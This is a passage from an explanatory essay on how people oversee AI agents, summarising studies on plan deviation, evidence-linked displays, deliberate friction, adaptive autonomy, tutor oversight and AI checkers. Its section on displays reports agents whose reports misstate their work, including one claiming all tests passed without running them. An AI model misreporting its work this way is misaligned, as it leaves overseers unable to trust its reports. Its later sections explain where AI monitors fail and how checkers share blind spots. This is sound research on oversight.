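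Newer agents also depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed the 5,851 coding sessions in a release of the SWE-chat collection. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a record of actions, agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Developers later changed the agent's code about as often whether or not it had kept to its plan, so dropping steps was not a sign of bad work. A typical plan had six steps and a typical session had 59 actions, so even an agent that keeps to its plan makes most of its choices after writing it.

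Limits can cover some of those later choices. The bookkeeper can state what the agent may not do without asking, even if she can't foresee what it will do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to an action's impact, with a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions such as payments and deletions. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, for example by writing drafts or doing a dry run first. The bookkeeper's agent could correct addresses freely but only draft emails, and keep the original accounts so that she could undo a merge. But somebody has to write these limits and keep them up to date, and a limit on emails doesn't stop the agent from merging accounts by a bad rule.

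A third option is to review finished work in batches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that the agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. For the merge, the agent would show the list of paired accounts, which the bookkeeper can check in about ten minutes. The list suits her better than a plan because it shows what the agent did, in terms she knows. The drawback is that one careless approval lets every mistake through.

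### Displays that tie claims to evidence

To check an agent's work, a user first has to find the relevant part of the record, and the agent's own report is a poor guide to it. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the final report referred to about one action in eleven. Some claims did not correspond to any action. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more closely its report tended to resemble that plan, so a user who compares the two may find that they agree even though the agent did something else.

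One remedy is to link each of an agent's claims to the action that supports it, and to mark claims that no action supports. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays of this kind in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent browsed the web to answer questions such as whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

The second study compared several displays. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, though each display came with different questions. Some people accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The third study therefore compared the checklist linked to the detailed record with the record alone. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

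| | Record alone | Record with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist helped participants find errors faster, but they found no more of them and were more confident about the ones they missed. Their small gain in accuracy came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. The false confidence may have arisen because the checklist showed a green tick for any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if it had not been. The results are rough because only 12 people took part. Participants could also look up the answers themselves, which may have hidden some of the checklist's benefit.

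A display probably helps most when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying an answer took less effort than working it out. A list showing the tax numbers of each merged pair side by side would meet this condition, because the bookkeeper can compare two numbers in seconds. If the display instead gave a paragraph on why the agent chose its rule, she would still have to work out which customers the rule affects.

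### Deliberate friction

A user may approve an AI's work without looking at the evidence, even when the evidence is good. Designers can add deliberate friction, a step that requires her to think before she can continue. In one version, she commits to her own judgment before seeing the AI's, so the AI's answer can't influence it. For example, a bookkeeper might first write down how she would recognise two records of the same customer. If she writes "same tax number" and the agent then reports that it used name and postcode, she will probably notice the difference.

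According to *AI Watchdog*, friction of this kind reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single, separate decisions. But in an experiment on judging violence risk in psychiatry (n = 373), three forms of friction failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need friction most.

Agents' plans are harder to judge than single recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five office writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

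Participants accepted the fewest flawed drafts after examining assumptions and the most after answering what-if questions. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and doing both exercises brought no extra benefit. In an analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, however, the odds of a correct judgment were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with none. The experiment therefore provides weak support for either kind of question.

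Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but people who answered them accepted more flawed drafts. A firm that chooses safeguards by staff preference could easily choose a poor one.

Friction also has to be rare. A 20-second question before each of the 900 emails would take five hours, and the bookkeeper would soon answer it as automatically as she clicks "approve". Asking the question once, before the merge, takes 20 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose questions such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" for high-stakes moments.

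### Adjusting autonomy to the situation

*Adaptive autonomy* means that an agent has more freedom in some situations than in others. It is a compromise between an agent that always asks, which wastes the user's attention, and one that never asks, which can go badly wrong.

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested this in a computer game set in an office. Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds with an AI robot, sorting books and filing documents from deliveries. Only the human could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels, so they had to cooperate. Ten people played with each of five versions of the robot. The adaptive version switched between the other four according to fixed rules. For example, it brought a label if it was confident about which colour the human needed, and otherwise it asked.

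| What the robot did when a change of action seemed useful | Average score | Average number of commands from the human |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 206 | 30 |
| Asked what to do | 197 | 31 |
| Suggested an action and waited | 203 | 19 |
| Acted and informed the human | 211 | 16 |
| Adapted to the situation | 220 | 17.5 |

The adaptive robot's teams had the highest average score, but scores varied so much within each group that none of the differences was significant. The clearer benefit was that people gave significantly fewer commands to the three robots that acted more independently. Teams with the adaptive robot or the one that always acted on its own also accepted significantly more deliveries, probably because players often could not see the doorbell. However, the robot that always acted on its own did about as well as the adaptive one. The game measured how much the team got done, not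 whether the human caught the robot's mistakes.

With adaptive autonomy, the user has to keep track of what the system will currently do without asking, a problem pilots know well. The rules also depend partly on the agent's confidence. In a pilot study for the game, the robot sometimes handed people a label of the wrong colour without asking, which confused and frustrated them. The bookkeeper's agent was also confident in its merge rule, so a rule based on confidence would have let it continue. Her firm could instead use facts that ordinary code can check, and stop the agent whenever it tries to merge two accounts with different tax numbers.

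### Clear roles and a choice of method

Overseers also need to know what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. This helps explain why those who tried to check everything found it frustrating. When participants discussed what would have helped, one of their main requests was a clear understanding of their role and tasks.

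Being able to choose a checking method is most useful to people who know what they are looking for. "Check the grades" can mean finding every error, making sure that nobody fails unfairly, or finding out whether the system is too generous, and each goal calls for a different method. To prevent unfair fails, a person could spend two minutes on each of the ten answers closest to the pass mark. To find out whether the system is too generous, they should look at a random sample. Participants liked being able to concentrate their effort, but some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not necessarily the ones with errors.

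### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who, as part of their normal job, oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Over three months, each tutor was supposed to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

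The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom, but the work was poor because it was repetitive, had no visible effect and gave them little contact with students. One tutor said reading the conversations felt "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors are there to help students. The tutors also did not know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave, and sometimes gave it contradictory feedback.

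After about two months, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to read | Tutors could concentrate on interesting ones, which made the work more stimulating. |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It gave them a sense of community. |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors valued them but wanted them more often. |
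| One update of the assistant based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work, but a single update was not enough. |
| A button for saving conversations for later | Tutors had little need for it, though one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. |
| Messages to students | Tutors could correct specific problems, but students could not reply, so it did little for contact. |

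The tutors' main doubt was whether their comments made any difference, and they still could not tell. The lecturer had deliberately withheld most of their feedback from the assistant until its quality was clear. Changing the interface cannot show an overseer an effect that she does not have, or settle how much help the assistant should give a student. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can reveal disagreements between tutors, but the people in charge have to decide what counts as a good answer.

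The ratings were more mixed than the workshop feedback. All but one tutor felt more competent at the task after the changes. However, all but one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, even though they had praised the sharing page, perhaps because it made them notice what was missing. The group was very small and used the new features for only about three weeks. The study also did not measure whether tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes, so it is evidence about motivation and not directly about safety. Motivation still matters for safety, since an overseer who thinks nobody will act on her comments has little reason to read carefully.

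### Training, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues list several measures employers could take. Staff could regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep their knowledge fresh, learn which errors to expect, and learn to notice when their attention is slipping. Rotating people between tasks and enforcing breaks would limit fatigue. The person who approves the work should also not benefit from its approval, which would rule out a bookkeeper who gets a bonus for sending invoices early.

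Practice takes time. Suppose a merge takes the bookkeeper four hours by hand and one hour with the agent, including checks. If she does one merge in ten by hand, the average time per merge rises from 60 to 78 minutes. The extra time may be justified if the practice helps her recognise a bad merge, but a manager will notice the lost minutes immediately and may never see the benefit.

The list also includes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. This would give the bookkeeper feedback she otherwise rarely gets and make errors more common, which should help her stay alert. But it measures her skill only roughly. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The firm also has to remove every planted error before the invoices go out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace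 surveillance, which employers could misuse to evaluate staff. Staff might then concentrate on finding planted errors instead of real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues drew these measures from research on automation and human-computer interaction, but did not test them on people who supervise agents. They expect no single measure to be enough. Combining several would take more of the time the agent was supposed to save.

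### Handing routine checks to another AI system

An AI checker could read all 34,000 words of the bookkeeper's record and check the last email as carefully as the first. The case for such a checker is strong where people are bored and the danger is easy to recognise. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check caught most of the dangerous commands that paid testers let through. Mitchell and colleagues, who otherwise want people to stay closely involved, also recommend automated checks for anything that requires no judgment.

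Deciding which of an agent's choices a person should see is harder. Sun and colleagues gave eight models a tool that groups the evidence scattered through a record by what the agent was doing. With the tool, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 37 to 61% of real coding sessions, compared with 34 to 55% without it. Models could also find the right passage but misunderstand it. When they were asked to explain how someone had altered a program's behaviour, the best model with the tool scored 0.73 out of 1 and the weakest scored 0.16. A monitor like this could alert a user to some choices she would have missed, but she could not assume the rest were harmless.

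One objection is that two AI systems may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and each of two checkers misses 20% of them. About four errors get past both checkers if their misses are independent, but 20 do if they miss the same ones, in which case the second checker adds nothing. The bookkeeper's agent treated a shared name and postcode as enough to identify a customer, and a similar model might accept the same evidence.

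Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the AI judge in their own research was too lenient. They used a small model to decide whether the record supported claims in agents' reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported, and rejected only seven of the 36 they found supported. It may have shared blind spots with the agents, since most of them came from the same model family. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not try a judge from another family, so the model may just have been too weak. A firm can reduce the risk of shared blind spots by using a different kind of check, such as code that compares tax numbers.

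Another objection is that somebody has to supervise the checker. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent completes 1,000 small jobs, 20 of them faulty, and the checker flags 80% of the faulty jobs and 5% of the sound ones. She gets 65 warnings, of which 16 are justified. The checker passes the other 935 jobs, including four faulty ones. If she inspects 50 of the 935 at random, she has only about a 20% chance of including any of the four. She could therefore use the checker for months without learning which faults it misses, and a model update could change this without her noticing.

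The third objection is about the work left for people. Suppose a reviewer handles 90 easy cases a day at one minute each and ten hard ones at ten minutes each, for a total of 190 minutes. If a checker takes over the easy cases, her workload falls to 100 minutes. If her employer fills the freed time with more hard cases, she will handle 19 in a row, without the routine ones that taught her what normal work looks like. This could be more tiring than the old mixture, and beginners would have no easy cases to learn on, but it could also be more interesting. The tutors enjoyed their work more when they could skip repetitive conversations, though they chose what to skip, and nobody judged them by the number of cases they handled.

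### Is it enough to be able to intervene?

Some researchers think a person only needs to be able to step in when it matters. Herrmann expects people to deal with too many automated processes at once to have the time or capacity to control each one continuously. He thinks they should monitor only on specific occasions, and that permanent suspicion would create needless work. On this view, the bookkeeper needs a good way to pause the agent, change what it is doing and let it continue.

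Supporters of occasional intervention can point to how badly constant involvement often works. People approve dangerous commands after dozens of harmless ones, and damage good plans by editing them. In the office game, the more independent robots needed far fewer commands, and their teams scored no worse. Experienced users of Claude Code give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. However, these findings mostly show that constant involvement takes a lot of effort or is ineffective, not that people who step in only occasionally will recognise the right moment.

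Mitchell and colleagues hold that people lose this ability unless they stay engaged. Consistent with this view, people in older experiments who had handed over a task were slower to take it back. The colonoscopy study also fits, because doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their centres had introduced it than before, though this result has other possible explanations. In the example of the trip to Japan, only people who followed the individual actions could correct the agent's choice. However, nobody has yet shown that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them.

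The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues accept preset limits, batch reviews and automated checks. Herrmann wants people to learn from their interventions. In his example, a plant operator with a spare pump at hand ignores a warning that the current one needs replacing, to find out whether the prediction is right.

They disagree mainly about how much of the ordinary work a person has to keep doing in order to notice trouble, which probably depends on the kind of trouble. Anybody can see that a car should stop parking itself while a group of preschoolers walks past. But a bookkeeper must have dealt with two customers to see that they are different firms when they share a name and postcode. If doing one merge in ten by hand is enough to maintain that knowledge, her firm can have a competent overseer and still get most of the benefit of the agent. If she has to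 do every second merge, the average job will take two and a half hours instead of one, and the firm may decide that it can do without her knowledge.
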